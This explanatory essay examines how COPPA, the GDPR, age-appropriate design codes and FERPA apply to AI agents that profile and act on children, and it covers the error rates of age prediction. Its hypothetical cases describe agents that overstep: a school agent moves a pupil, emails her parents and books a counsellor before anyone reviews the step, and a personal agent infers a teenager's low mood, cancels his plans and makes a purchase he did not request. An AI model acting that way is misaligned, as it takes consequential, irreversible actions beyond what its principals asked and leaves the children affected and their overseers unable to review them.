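# Legal limits on automated decisions about children, and how they apply to AI agents

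## How a prediction about a child becomes an action, and which laws apply

Schools, games companies, social networks and app makers use software to predict things about children. They may predict which pupils are likely to fail a course, which video a nine-year-old will watch next, or whether a chatbot user is under 18. Some of these predictions are only displayed on a screen, but others lead to actions that affect the child, such as a move to a different class, a locked account or a letter home.

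Much of the law that limits this practice comes from four sources. COPPA is the US children's online privacy statute. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is Europe's general law on personal data, and its Article 22 covers automated decisions. The UK and several US states have adopted age-appropriate design codes, which set rules for online services that children are likely to use. US law on school records, chiefly FERPA, governs what schools do with the files they keep. Legislators wrote most of these rules with databases, advertising networks and scoring software in mind. Companies now also sell AI agents that can send a letter or change a timetable themselves, and it is still largely unsettled how far the older rules apply to them.

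### Collecting, inferring, deciding, acting

Suppose a 12-year-old does her mathematics homework on a website that her school pays for. In the collection step, the site records her answers, the time she spends on each one, how often she asks for a hint and how late at night she logs in. In the inference step, software compares her record with those of earlier pupils and estimates that she has a 70 per cent chance of failing the course. This is an inference because the software derived the figure; she never told anyone that she was struggling, and no teacher entered it. The decision is to move her to a slower group. The action follows on Monday, when her timetable changes and she goes to a different room.

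These steps are legally distinct, although people combine them in conversation ("the algorithm put her in the bottom group"). A consent rule applies when data is collected, and it may not cover what a company later concludes from data it lawfully holds. A rule about automated decisions doesn't apply if a score sits unused in a database. The steps also go wrong in different ways. The homework log can accurately record the activity on her account, but the estimate can still be wrong because her older brother sometimes uses her login. Putting her in the slower group can be a poor decision even if the estimate is right, because that group has had three supply teachers since September.

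European law calls the inference step profiling, which means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Article 4 of the GDPR gives examples, including health, behaviour, reliability, location and performance at work. It doesn't mention school performance, but the list is open-ended, and a prediction about a pupil's marks plainly fits the definition. The 70 per cent figure is inferred data, meaning information about a person that a system derives from other data rather than information the person supplied. This distinction matters because a law that covers only the information a child supplies can leave out the most sensitive information a company holds about her.

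A solely automated decision is one that a system makes without meaningful human involvement. The hardest part to judge is usually whether the involvement is meaningful. A head of mathematics who reads the girl's work and overrules the software one time in five is meaningfully involved, but one who approves forty moves in a minute without opening a file probably isn't. Article 22 covers a solely automated decision only if it has a legal effect on a person or an effect of similar weight, such as loss of access to education. Expelling the girl would qualify, but it is arguable whether changing her mathematics group would.

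Under European and UK law, the controller is responsible for all this. The controller is whoever decides why and how to use the personal data. In the homework example, that is normally the school, and the website company follows the school's instructions. If the company also uses pupils' answers to improve its own products, it becomes a controller for that second use and takes on the legal duties.

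### What separates an agent from a classifier

The software that produced the 70 per cent estimate is a classifier. It takes a fixed set of inputs, returns a label or a score, and stops. The estimate does not affect the girl until a person or another program uses it.

An AI agent is a system built on a language model (the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that plans and carries out several steps with tools, memory and limited human direction. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes agentic AI as generative AI combined with additional tools and new ways of interacting with the world, which lets it automate "more open-ended tasks". A developer or user gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as searching a gradebook or sending an email. The model writes a request to use one of the tools, and ordinary software executes the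 request and returns the result. The model uses the result to select the next step, and the cycle repeats until the model treats the goal as met or runs into a limit. Memory is usually text that the system saves and later feeds back into the model, so a conclusion from October can affect what the agent does in March.

Each of these features changes how a prediction can affect a child. An agent with tools can fetch data that nobody planned to use for the purpose. For example, after finding a run of low marks, it may check the attendance register and then a counsellor's notes. An open-ended goal such as "help pupils who are falling behind" leaves the agent to decide what counts as falling behind and what counts as help. An agent with memory can keep using old inferences after the facts behind them have changed. Most importantly, an agent can alter the child's situation before anyone has reviewed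 the prediction. A school can ignore a score it finds to be wrong, but it cannot take back an email the agent has already sent to the child's parents.

The difference is one of degree. Plenty of older software acts on a score without a person involved, for instance by locking an account when a fraud estimate passes a threshold. But a programmer wrote the rule for which score triggers which act in advance, and an auditor can read it. An agent chooses from a wide range of acts as it goes. Its four steps also don't stay in order, since the agent may infer something else from the parents' angry reply to the email and act again.

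Consumer agents can already do much of this. Meta's Muse sends email, books travel, fills out forms and negotiates for its user, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). OpenAI's dots each have their own computer and work across the apps the user connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Bonifacic's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (2026) reported their arrival on the company's $20-a-month plan on 2 December. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) say that ChatGPT Work, its tool for longer tasks, can respond when a new Gmail message arrives and operate websites where the user has signed in, but always asks for confirmation before a consequential step such as a payment.

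Makers have tended to reserve agents for adults. Meta sets a minimum age of 18 for Muse. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) set the same minimum for ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. Muse's age limit may not keep teenagers away. In TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?*, campaigners said that Muse and its planned keychain companion create severe risks for children, partly because they look like toys.

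Ordinary chatbots are open to younger users, and the boundary between chatbots and agents is shifting. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI places anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, or whom its system estimates to be under 18, in a separate teenage version of ChatGPT. That version can already use very personal data, since eligible American teenagers can connect Apple Health and supported medical records, according to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*. The health feature is on by default, and a parent with a linked account can turn it off. To connect records, the teenager must still sign in to a provider and grant permission.

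### Two test cases

Two hypothetical examples, each involving an AI agent and a child, show where the rules apply and where they don't. The examples don't specify the child's home country because the answers depend on it.

In the first case, a deputy head sets up the school agent in September and instructs it to find pupils at risk of failing mathematics and get them help early. It can read the gradebook, the attendance register, the teachers' comments and the logs of the homework site. It can also change the timetable, send email from the school's account and add appointments to the counsellor's calendar. One Sunday night in November, it works through the year group. The 12-year-old's quiz marks have dropped for five weeks, so the agent checks her attendance, finds three missed Mondays and predicts that she will fail. It moves her to another group, writes to her parents to explain why and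 books her a session with the counsellor on Wednesday. Her teacher finds out on Monday morning, when the girl does not turn up for class.

The agent may well be right about her, or it may have misread three orthodontist's appointments. Either way, her parents have already opened an email predicting that she will fail, and her old group has seen that she is gone. Suppose instead that the school requires the deputy head to approve every move, and that he reads the file before he does. The agent still collects the same data and makes the same inference, but the decision is no longer solely automated, so Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies to it, although the rest of the GDPR still does.

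The personal agent belongs to a 15-year-old boy. He connects it to his email, calendar and a payment account, asks it to manage his week, and gives it standing permission to make small purchases. It reads his messages from friends and teachers, and it can see which practices he accepts and cancels, what he buys and when. It infers from food orders at one in the morning and two skipped football sessions that he is sleeping badly and in a low mood, and it saves that conclusion to memory. Then it declines a friend's invitation for Friday, tells the coach that the boy will miss Saturday, and buys a one-month subscription to a sleep app.

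He didn't ask for any of these things individually, though he might have agreed to all of them. No adult in his life knows that the prediction exists. The inference about his mood comes close to health data, for which the GDPR has stricter rules. His inbox is also full of messages from other teenagers who never connected anything to an agent. The controller is harder to identify here than in the school, because the boy chose the goal but the company that built the agent determined how it pursues goals.

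### The four regimes

Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has enforced a rule under it since 2000. The Act applies to operators, which are companies that run a commercial website or online service and either aim it at children under 13 or actually know they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. With some exceptions, an operator must get verifiable parental consent before collecting a child's personal information. The method of consent must be reasonably designed to ensure that the person agreeing is the child's parent. COPPA mainly regulates collection, though it also imposes duties on the use, disclosure, security and deletion of the information collected. It has no general rule on automated decisions.

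The GDPR dates from 2016 and has applied across the European Union since May 2018. It binds controllers, including those outside the EU that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It applies to all four steps, because nearly anything a computer does with personal data needs a legal basis under it. Article 22 covers the decision step and gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a solely automated decision that affects them significantly. The UK kept its own copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten its version of Article 22.

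Age-appropriate design codes are the newest of the four. The ICO wrote the UK's code, which took effect in September 2020 and gave companies a year to comply. It applies to online services that people under 18 are likely to use, even if the services were designed for adults. It makes the best interests of the child (a standard from family law and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child that puts the child's welfare first) a primary consideration in design. The code mainly limits collection and inference. Services should collect little data, and they should switch profiling off by default unless they have a compelling reason not to. The code doesn't cover schools acting as schools, but it may cover companies that sell them software. California passed a similar statute in 2022, which an industry group soon challenged in court, and other states have followed with their own versions.

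The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) dates from 1974 and binds American schools and colleges that receive certain funds from the Department of Education. Cole (2021), in *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)*, a legal guide for members of Congress, identifies two core requirements. A school must let parents see their child's education records, and it may not release those records without the parents' written consent, subject to a fairly long list of exceptions. An education record is one that relates directly to a student and that a school, or someone acting for it, maintains. FERPA therefore governs the records a school keeps and who may see them. If a school keeps its records properly, FERPA does not stop it from drawing inferences from them or moving a pupil on the basis of those inferences.

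Of the four steps, these laws cover collection most fully and action least. None of them has a rule specifically for software that emails a parent or cancels a football practice. They apply to such acts indirectly, when the act uses personal data, discloses a record or carries out a decision that required human involvement.

Age decides a good deal too, and the four regimes draw the line in different places.

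| Law | Whom it protects | The girl, 12 | The boy, 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA | Children under 13 | Applies to online services that collect data from her | Does not apply |
| Age-appropriate design codes | Users under 18 | Apply to online services she is likely to use | Apply to online services he is likely to use |
| GDPR, consent to online services (Article 8) | Children below an age that each country sets, between 13 and 16 | Too young to consent alone in any country | Depends on the country |
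| GDPR, automated decisions (Article 22) | People of any age | Applies | Applies |
| FERPA | Students; parents hold the rights until the student turns 18 or enters college | Her parents hold the rights | His parents hold the rights, over school records only |

Article 8 matters only when a service relies on consent as its legal basis for using the data. In that case, the boy can consent for himself in France, where the age is 15, and in the UK, where it is 13. In Germany the age is 16, so the service needs a parent's consent. In the United States, COPPA no longer protects him because it covers only children under 13, and FERPA covers his school records but not his inbox. Protection for the data his agent reads therefore depends largely on his state's laws.

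For most of these limits to help him, his age also has to be known or guessed. If he gave an adult's date of birth to use an agent whose maker allows only adults, Article 22 still covers him, since it has no age limit. But a setting that the company switches off for users it believes are under 18 will stay on.

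## How a service decides that a user is a child

Unlike Article 22, COPPA and the design codes apply only when a service targets children, is likely to attract them, or has learned that a particular user is a child. The wording of these conditions can give a company a reason to learn its users' ages or to avoid learning them.

### When the duties begin

COPPA covers a service that is "directed to children" under 13, whatever the company knows about any one visitor. The FTC judges this from factors including subject matter, animated characters, music, the age of the models, the advertising and evidence of who visits. In 2025 it added marketing plans, reviews and the ages of users on similar services. If children are the primary audience, the operator must treat every visitor as a child. A mixed-audience service, which targets children but not as its main audience, may ask visitors their age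 first and apply COPPA only to those under 13.

The statute applies to a general-audience service only if the service has actual knowledge that a user is under 13. It doesn't define actual knowledge, but a service normally has it when a user enters a date of birth at sign-up that shows they are under 13, or when a parent emails to say so. The FTC has long said that such a service has no duty to investigate its users' ages, so a company that never asks can often avoid being covered by the law.

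The design codes instead apply to services that under-18s are "likely to access". The ICO reads "likely" as more probable than not, and considers the content, its appeal to children and any measures that keep them out. California's statute adds indicators such as advertising aimed at children and the company's own audience research. A company that doesn't ask for users' dates of birth can still be covered by these codes.

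Two bills pending in Congress, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) and the Senate's version of an updated COPPA (COPPA 2.0), would widen the knowledge test. They would add "knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances", a phrase from the Federal Trade Commission Act. A company would be treated as knowing what its evidence plainly showed about a user's age, even if nobody there had drawn that conclusion. COPPA 2.0 would also extend protection to teenagers under 17.

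| Test | Where it appears | What counts | Position of a company that never asks for ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed to children | COPPA | The service's content, marketing and audience | Covered if it targets under-13s |
| Actual knowledge | COPPA | What the company knows about a particular user | Usually not covered |
| Likely to be accessed by children | Design codes | The probable audience | Covered if under-18s are likely to use it |
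| Fairly implied knowledge | KOSA and COPPA 2.0 (bills) | What the available evidence shows | Covered if the evidence points to a minor |

The homework site in the school case is easy to classify because it targets children. The personal agent is harder because its maker has a sign-up form with an adult's date of birth, but the agent reads emails from the boy's teachers and a team sheet for an under-16 football match. No employee has seen the emails or the team sheet, and whether text that has passed through a model counts as something the company actually knows is largely untested. A regulator would have a much easier argument under the implied-knowledge test.

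### Age prediction in ChatGPT

Age assurance is any method of establishing or estimating a user's age, such as checking identity documents or predicting age from behaviour. Prediction is itself profiling, and it follows the same four steps as the school's forecast about the 12-year-old. A service collects signals, infers an age, assigns the user to a category and changes what the user can do.

OpenAI began introducing age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user talks about. When the prediction is uncertain or there is too little information, the system defaults to the teenage version.

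The age estimate can change, so an adult who has used ChatGPT for a year may still be moved to the teenage version. The account stays active, and the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. The teenage version reduces graphic violence, risky viral challenges, content that promotes extreme dieting or beauty standards, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. It also limits some features and has no advertising.

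An adult can appeal through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. A selfie without an ID can only produce another estimate, based on the adult's face instead of their behaviour. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. Once the adult has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults who had been put in the teenage version and thought that proving their age invaded their privacy.

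The opposite error, taking a teenager for an adult, is harder to correct because the teenager has little reason to object. A parent with a linked account may receive notice that the teenager's protections are about to end. But according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, only the teenager can complete the age check, not the parent.

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's media non-profit Common Sense Media, tested how well the system catches teenagers who register as adults. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, reports that none of the adult-registered test accounts switched to the teenage version, even though testers tried over many days and told the chatbot they were 13, which it acknowledged. The test accounts lacked the months of history that the model may rely on, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary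 teenagers. It does suggest that telling the chatbot one's age may change nothing. If a user typed "I'm 12" and the company kept treating her as an adult, the COPPA question would arise directly, because the company would hold her own statement of her age.

### Alerts when the system predicts distress

ChatGPT also looks for signs that a teenager is in danger, a far more sensitive inference than age. A parent can receive an alert only if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, trained reviewers assess serious concerns about self-harm or disordered eating before the company alerts a parent. Concerns about violence may follow a different process. The alert describes the type of concern but includes no part of the conversation. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, which ends the alerts.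 If the teenager unlinks them, the parent learns of it.

If reviewers examine the case and can decline to send the alert, the decision has meaningful human involvement, which matters legally. By contrast, software alone normally assigns the age category. Review reduces privacy, however, because a stranger may read some of what a teenager believed was private.

OpenAI's plans for contacting the authorities have been less settled. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the parents and, if it could not, would contact the authorities in a case of imminent harm. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* described the process for reaching police or emergency services as still in development. The current help page covers notices to parents and advises them to call the emergency services themselves if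 someone is in immediate danger.

Outside tests have found that the alerts often don't arrive. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes the Youth AI Safety Institute's trials on accounts linked to a parent. One tester, posing as a 13-year-old, discussed harming herself for 15 minutes, and another spent 30 minutes in a conversation that included a statement of suicidal intent. Neither conversation produced an alert, nor did sessions of up to an hour. The institute received no alerts across more than a dozen new linked accounts. It got them only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and concluded that the system probably depends more on accumulated history than on the severity of what a teenager says.

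A delay in activation may explain part of this. OpenAI warns that alerts may not start until a few hours after a family links its accounts, so a test run right after linking could fail for that reason alone. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky asked in August how long notifications take to arrive, how often the system misses a case and how many families have linked accounts. Without those figures, it is hard to tell whether the alerts protect many teenagers or mainly reassure their parents.

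### How often age estimates are wrong

The best independent measurements are of software that estimates age from a photograph of a face, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) continually tests. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes a test on about eleven million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. As of the August 2025 update, the results covered 33 algorithms. On the immigration-office photographs, the most accurate algorithm was off by an average of 2.2 years for people aged 18 to 24, and the least accurate by 5.9.

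An average error of two years makes a cut-off at exactly 18 unreliable for anyone near that age, so many age checks use a buffer. Under a "Challenge 25" policy, the software passes people who look 25 or older and sends everyone else to a further check, such as an ID. The share of 17-year-olds it wrongly passed ranged from 1.9 per cent for the best algorithm to 52 per cent for the worst.

The buffer puts much of the burden of proving age on young adults. The algorithm that wrongly passed 1.9 per cent of 17-year-olds passed only 3 per cent of 18-year-olds and 10 per cent of 20-year-olds. Out of a thousand 18-year-olds, 970 would have to show proof of age, such as a passport.

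Error rates also differ between groups. One of the more accurate algorithms wrongly passed about 7 per cent of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa and none of the 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe. Poorer photographs raised the false positive rate, which matters because teenagers' selfies are rarely as well lit as photographs taken in an immigration office. Hanaoka and colleagues didn't measure the effect of make-up or disguise.

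Age estimation software is improving. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that by May 2026 the lowest Challenge 25 false positive rate was 1.7 per cent. False negatives, where the software wrongly judges someone too young, remain more common. One new algorithm had false negative rates of 6.0 per cent for women and 12.8 per cent for men, among the lowest NIST had recorded.

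ChatGPT predicts age from users' behaviour, and none of this measures that method. The main public figure for its error rate comes from a leak. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's system had at times classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults. The article also said that about 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week. If the error rate held across all of them, the system would have treated about 12 million minors as adults.

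The number of adults the system misclassifies depends on how many adults use the service, so even a small error rate can affect many people. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in September 2026, and roughly one in ten may be a minor. In a group of a million users with that mix, 100,000 are minors and 900,000 are adults. The number of minors the system misses is 100,000 times its error rate for minors, and the number of adults it wrongly restricts is 900,000 times its error rate for adults. OpenAI's error rate for adults isn't public, so the rates below are illustrative, except the 12 per cent for minors.

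| Error rate for minors | Error rate for adults | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors | Adults as a share of everyone in the teenage version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 2,000 | 18,000 | 16% |
| 5% | 5% | 5,000 | 45,000 | 32% |
| 12% | 12% | 12,000 | 108,000 | 55% |
| 5% | 20% | 5,000 | 180,000 | 65% |

If the system misclassifies 12 per cent of minors and 12 per cent of adults, it correctly places 88,000 minors in the teenage version and wrongly adds 108,000 adults, so most of the people under a child's restrictions would be adults. The last row shows what can happen when a company treats doubtful users as minors, as OpenAI says it does. The system misses fewer minors than in the row above, but 72,000 more adults have to accept the restrictions or prove their age.

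The totals don't show the ages of the minors the system misses. In the face tests, software was much less likely to pass a 14-year-old as 25 than to pass a 17-year-old. If behavioural prediction fails in the same way, most of the missed minors would be close to 18, which is less worrying than missing 13-year-olds. No published figure shows whether this is true of ChatGPT.

### The FTC's policy statement of February 2026

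Under COPPA, a face scan or an ID is personal information, so a service normally needs a parent's consent before collecting either from a child. But a service that uses them to check ages doesn't know whether a user is a child until it has the result.

On 25 February 2026 the FTC (2026) announced that it would not bring COPPA enforcement actions against certain operators that collect, use or disclose personal information solely to determine a user's age. The statement covers general-audience and mixed-audience services. A site mainly for under-13s must still assume that its visitors are children and shouldn't collect age information at all, according to Keller and Heckman's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Policy Statement Promoting Age Verification Technology*.

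The promise applies only if the operator gives clear notice, keeps the data reasonably secure, ensures that outside vendors protect it and uses it for nothing else, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Issues COPPA Policy Statement on Age Verification*. The operator must also delete the data promptly once it has served its purpose, take reasonable steps to choose a method likely to give reasonably accurate results, and obey the rest of COPPA, according to Mondaq's *FTC Issues Policy Statement Clarifying Age Verification Technology Under COPPA*. The FTC did not set an error rate for "reasonably accurate", so the NIST figures leave wide room for argument about which products qualify.

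The statement is a promise about enforcement, and the FTC can still investigate individual cases. The statement also does not bind anyone else. Cooley's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy to Incentivize Use of Age Verification* (2026) notes that state privacy laws may still apply to data collected for age checks, and that the statement does not specify when or how a service must check ages.

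The FTC's statement also fits behavioural prediction poorly. An operator collects a selfie for an age check only to determine age, and can delete it the same day. A prediction from months of conversations uses data that the company collected to run the chatbot and will normally keep. Because that data wasn't collected solely to determine age, the company probably can't count on the FTC's promise. The statement therefore removes a legal obstacle to asking for a face or an ID, but does less for companies that predict age from data they already have.

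### Whether protecting minors costs everyone privacy

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, has long opposed laws that require age checks. It argues that a service can't identify minors without checking everyone, so a law meant to protect children's data leads companies to collect more data about all their users. Adults lose the ability to read or speak anonymously, and people without an ID may lose access altogether. The collected documents also become a target for hackers. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said a breach at a customer-service contractor might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review age-related appeals.

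Companies that check ages accept part of this objection. Altman called asking for an ID "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one. A service can reduce the loss of privacy by estimating age from a photograph without storing it, or by using an outside checker that reports the result without passing on the document. Users still have to trust the checker to delete what it says it deletes.

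A service can instead predict age from data it already holds, so that only the adults it misclassifies need to show an ID. In the million-user example with 12 per cent errors, that would be up to 108,000 adults, compared with all 900,000 under a universal ID check. But the service still profiles every user, and it may have a reason to keep longer histories if these improve its predictions. On ChatGPT, an adult can end the profiling by verifying their age through Persona, which requires a selfie or an ID.

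Alternatively, a service can give every user the protections meant for children, so that it does not need to know anyone's age. Under the UK code, a service may either establish users' ages with a certainty that suits the risks or apply the code's standards to all users. California's law offered a similar choice, and the industry challenged its age-estimation clause, among other provisions, in NetChoice v. Bonta.

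How well this works depends on the protection. Adults lose little when a service collects less data, keeps location tracking off and deletes old inferences, though the company may lose advertising revenue. They lose more when a chatbot limits what it will discuss, because they have a strong claim to read and write about violence, sex and suicide. Age checks are therefore easier to justify for content than for privacy settings. For the personal agent, most of what would help the boy is a matter of privacy. Its maker could require confirmation before any purchase and keep guesses about mood out of the agent's memory for every customer, without knowing that this one is 15.

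## Parental consent before a child's data is collected: COPPA

COPPA requires the operator of a covered service to get a parent's consent before collecting, using or disclosing a child's personal information. The statute is short, and most of the detailed requirements are in the COPPA Rule, a regulation that the FTC issued in 1999 and amended in 2013 and 2025. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the 2025 changes.

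### From the notice to the penalty

The *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, available in the eCFR, the US government's online text of federal regulations, requires an operator to give two notices. The operator starts by telling the parent, in a direct notice, what information it intends to collect, how it will use that information, and which third parties will receive it and why. It must also post a longer notice on its site that includes its policy on how long it keeps children's data.

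The parent then has to give verifiable consent. The approved methods include a signed form, a payment card, a call with trained staff, a check of a government ID, and a quiz that a 12-year-old in the household couldn't pass. An operator that doesn't disclose the child's information to anyone else can use a cheaper method, an email or text message followed by a confirmation. Most of these methods show that an adult took part, and the operator assumes that the adult is the parent. Even the adult's participation can be doubtful. When the FTC decided in 2025 that a card check no longer required a charge, one certification company objected that children under 13 increasingly have debit cards. The FTC replied that the company had offered no data.

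Consent covers only the practices in the notice, so an operator that makes a material change to them has to ask the parent again. An operator also can't make a game or other activity conditional on the child giving more information than the activity reasonably needs.

A parent who has consented can later review the information collected from the child, stop further use of it and have it deleted. The operator may respond by closing the child's account, which makes these rights hard to use if the child depends on the service for homework.

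The operator may keep the information only as long as is reasonably necessary for the purposes for which it was collected, and never indefinitely. Its written policy has to state those purposes, the business need for keeping the data and a timeframe for deletion. Games companies asked to keep records of scores and purchases without a time limit, and the FTC refused. But an operator may list several purposes, including improving its product and personalising content, and broad purposes can justify keeping data for a long time.

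A violation of the COPPA Rule counts as a violation of an FTC trade rule, so the government can seek civil penalties in court, up to $53,088 per violation in 2025. State attorneys general can also sue, but COPPA gives parents no right to sue.

### What counts as information collected from a child

The Rule defines personal information as "individually identifiable information about an individual collected online" and lists examples, such as names, email addresses, photographs, voice recordings, precise locations and numbers that can be used to recognise a device over time. The last item is a catch-all for information about the child or her parents that the operator "collects online from the child and combines with an identifier". For example, the name of a child's favourite toy becomes personal information when a company stores it with her email address.

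COPPA covers only information collected "from the child". In the school case, the homework company collects the girl's answers, hint requests and late-night logins from her and files them under her name, so COPPA covers them, although schools can often consent to such products in place of parents. The attendance register and the teachers' comments also describe her, but school staff wrote them. If the school passed them to the company, COPPA would not cover them, because the company would not have collected them from her.

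The forecast that she has a 70 per cent chance of failing is harder to classify, because nobody supplied it. In 2019 the FTC asked the public whether the definition should include inferred data. In a proposal announced in December 2023 and published in the Federal Register (2024), it declined to add such data, reasoning that the statute concerns collection from a child and gives it no authority over data from other sources. But it added that an inference could still come under the Rule if a company combined it with data that already counts as personal information, because the catch-all would then apply.

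Consumer Reports argued that an inference about a child is information "concerning the child", and that parents should be told about it and be able to delete it, especially when a company could base a significant decision on it. The Entertainment Software Association, which represents games companies, asked the FTC to confirm that the catch-all excludes inferences a company hasn't collected from a child. The FTC left the wording unchanged in the final amendments, *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025). It accepted that inferred data can be sensitive, but concluded that COPPA can't cover inferences derived from sources other than a child.

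That leaves open the most common case, in which a company infers something about a child from what she typed and clicked. A literal reading of the Rule would exclude this inference, because software produced it and nobody collected it from the child. On the other reading, the inference is the child's own information in processed form, and a company shouldn't be able to avoid the Rule by storing "likely to fail" in place of her wrong answers. The FTC's 2024 remark fits the second reading better, but the agency wrote only that such data "could" come under the Rule, and it didn't repeat the remark when it discussed inferred data in 2025.

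Even on the literal reading, COPPA limits how a company makes the forecast. Running her answers through a predictive model is a use of personal information, so the company has to describe it in the notice and get consent. The two readings lead to different results once the forecast exists, because the parent's rights and the retention limit apply to personal information collected from the child. If the forecast falls outside that category, the company could keep "likely to fail" in her file even after her parents had all her answers erased.

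The FTC drew a similar line for biometric data in its 2025 amendments, which added biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, voiceprints, facial templates and gait patterns to the definition of personal information. The proposal had also included any "data derived from voice data, gait data, or facial data". Companies objected that this would cover, for example, a reading app's assessment of a child's pronunciation, and the FTC dropped the phrase because it might include data that can't identify anyone. A recording of a child's voice and a voiceprint that can identify her are therefore personal information, but a score for how anxious she sounded is not, unless the catch-all applies to it.

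### Personalisation without a parent's consent

A service does not need a parent's consent if it collects only a persistent identifier, such as a cookie number or a device's IP address, and uses it solely to support its "internal operations". These operations include keeping the service running and secure, showing advertisements based on the page rather than the viewer, and personalising content. The service may not use the identifier to contact a specific person, for instance through behavioural advertising, or "to amass a profile on a specific individual", except as the permitted operations require.

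Personalising content is hard to separate from profiling, and the Rule gives no test for where one becomes the other. Suppose a cartoon site gives each browser a number and asks for no names. To choose the next video for a nine-year-old, it records what that browser has played and guesses what the viewer will like. The site is personalising content if it uses the guess only to pick cartoons, but it is plainly amassing a profile if it keeps adding guesses about the child's age, family income and bedtime.

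Companies care so much about the catch-all because this exception applies only when the operator collects an identifier "and no other personal information". If a guess stored beside a cookie number becomes personal information, the cartoon site holds more than an identifier and loses the exception, even though the Rule expressly allows it to personalise. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to FTC on Proposed Update to the COPPA Rule* made this objection and said that the FTC had mischaracterised the statute. Epic Games and the Entertainment Software Association suggested a carve-out for inferences used only for internal operations. The FTC kept the old text, so the conflict remains.

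The FTC considered two ways of narrowing the exception and adopted neither. A group of state attorneys general wanted it to cover only choices that users make themselves, such as a layout or a favourite topic, and to exclude personalisation based on what they search for, buy and watch. The FTC itself had proposed barring operators from relying on the exception to prompt children to use a service more. Critics pointed out that this would also block homework reminders and notices that it is a player's turn in a chess game, and the FTC agreed that the wording was too broad. The FTC did add a requirement that operators state in their online notices, in general terms, which internal operations they use identifiers for and how they prevent other uses.

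The exception is of little help to the maker of an AI agent. An agent that reads email collects names, addresses and messages as soon as it starts, so the maker needs a parent's consent.

### Separate consent for AI training and other disclosures

Before 2025, parents could already agree to a service's own use of their child's data while refusing to let it disclose the data to third parties. The amended Rule requires the operator to get separate consent for these disclosures unless they are integral to the service. The FTC explained that a disclosure is integral if it is necessary to provide the product or service the consumer is asking for. Disclosures for money, for advertising, or "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral.

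Suppose the homework company sends the girl's wrong answer to a language-model developer, which returns a hint. She asked for the hint, so the disclosure is integral to the service. If the developer also keeps the answer to train its next model, the homework company needs a second consent from her parents, or from whoever may consent for them, and it can't deny her the service if they refuse.

The FTC's statement on AI training concerns disclosures to third parties. A company that trains its own model on children's data isn't disclosing that data, so the ordinary consent to collection and use can cover the training if the notice described it. The requirement therefore burdens a small app that relies on an outside model more than a large company that builds its own.

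Deletion is difficult in both cases. The Rule defines deleting as removing information so that the operator can't retrieve it in the normal course of business. A company can delete a file of homework answers in that sense, but it is much less clear whether the company could still retrieve the answers from a model trained on them, because models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. The FTC did not resolve this question in the 2025 amendments, though in individual cases it has sometimes ordered companies to destroy such models.

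### What the FTC has penalised

In March 2022 the FTC settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight that recorded their food, exercise and weight. According to the FTC, the sign-up process encouraged younger children to say they were at least 13, and hundreds of users later changed their birth dates to show they were younger but kept their accounts. WW also kept children's data indefinitely unless a parent asked the company to delete it. It paid $1.5 million, deleted the data it had collected without proper consent and had to destroy any models or algorithms built with that data. The penalty was small for a company of WW's size, but losing a model can cost more than a fine. COPPA's definition of personal information may not cover models and algorithms derived from children's data, and because the case settled, no court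 ruled on whether COPPA requires companies to destroy them.

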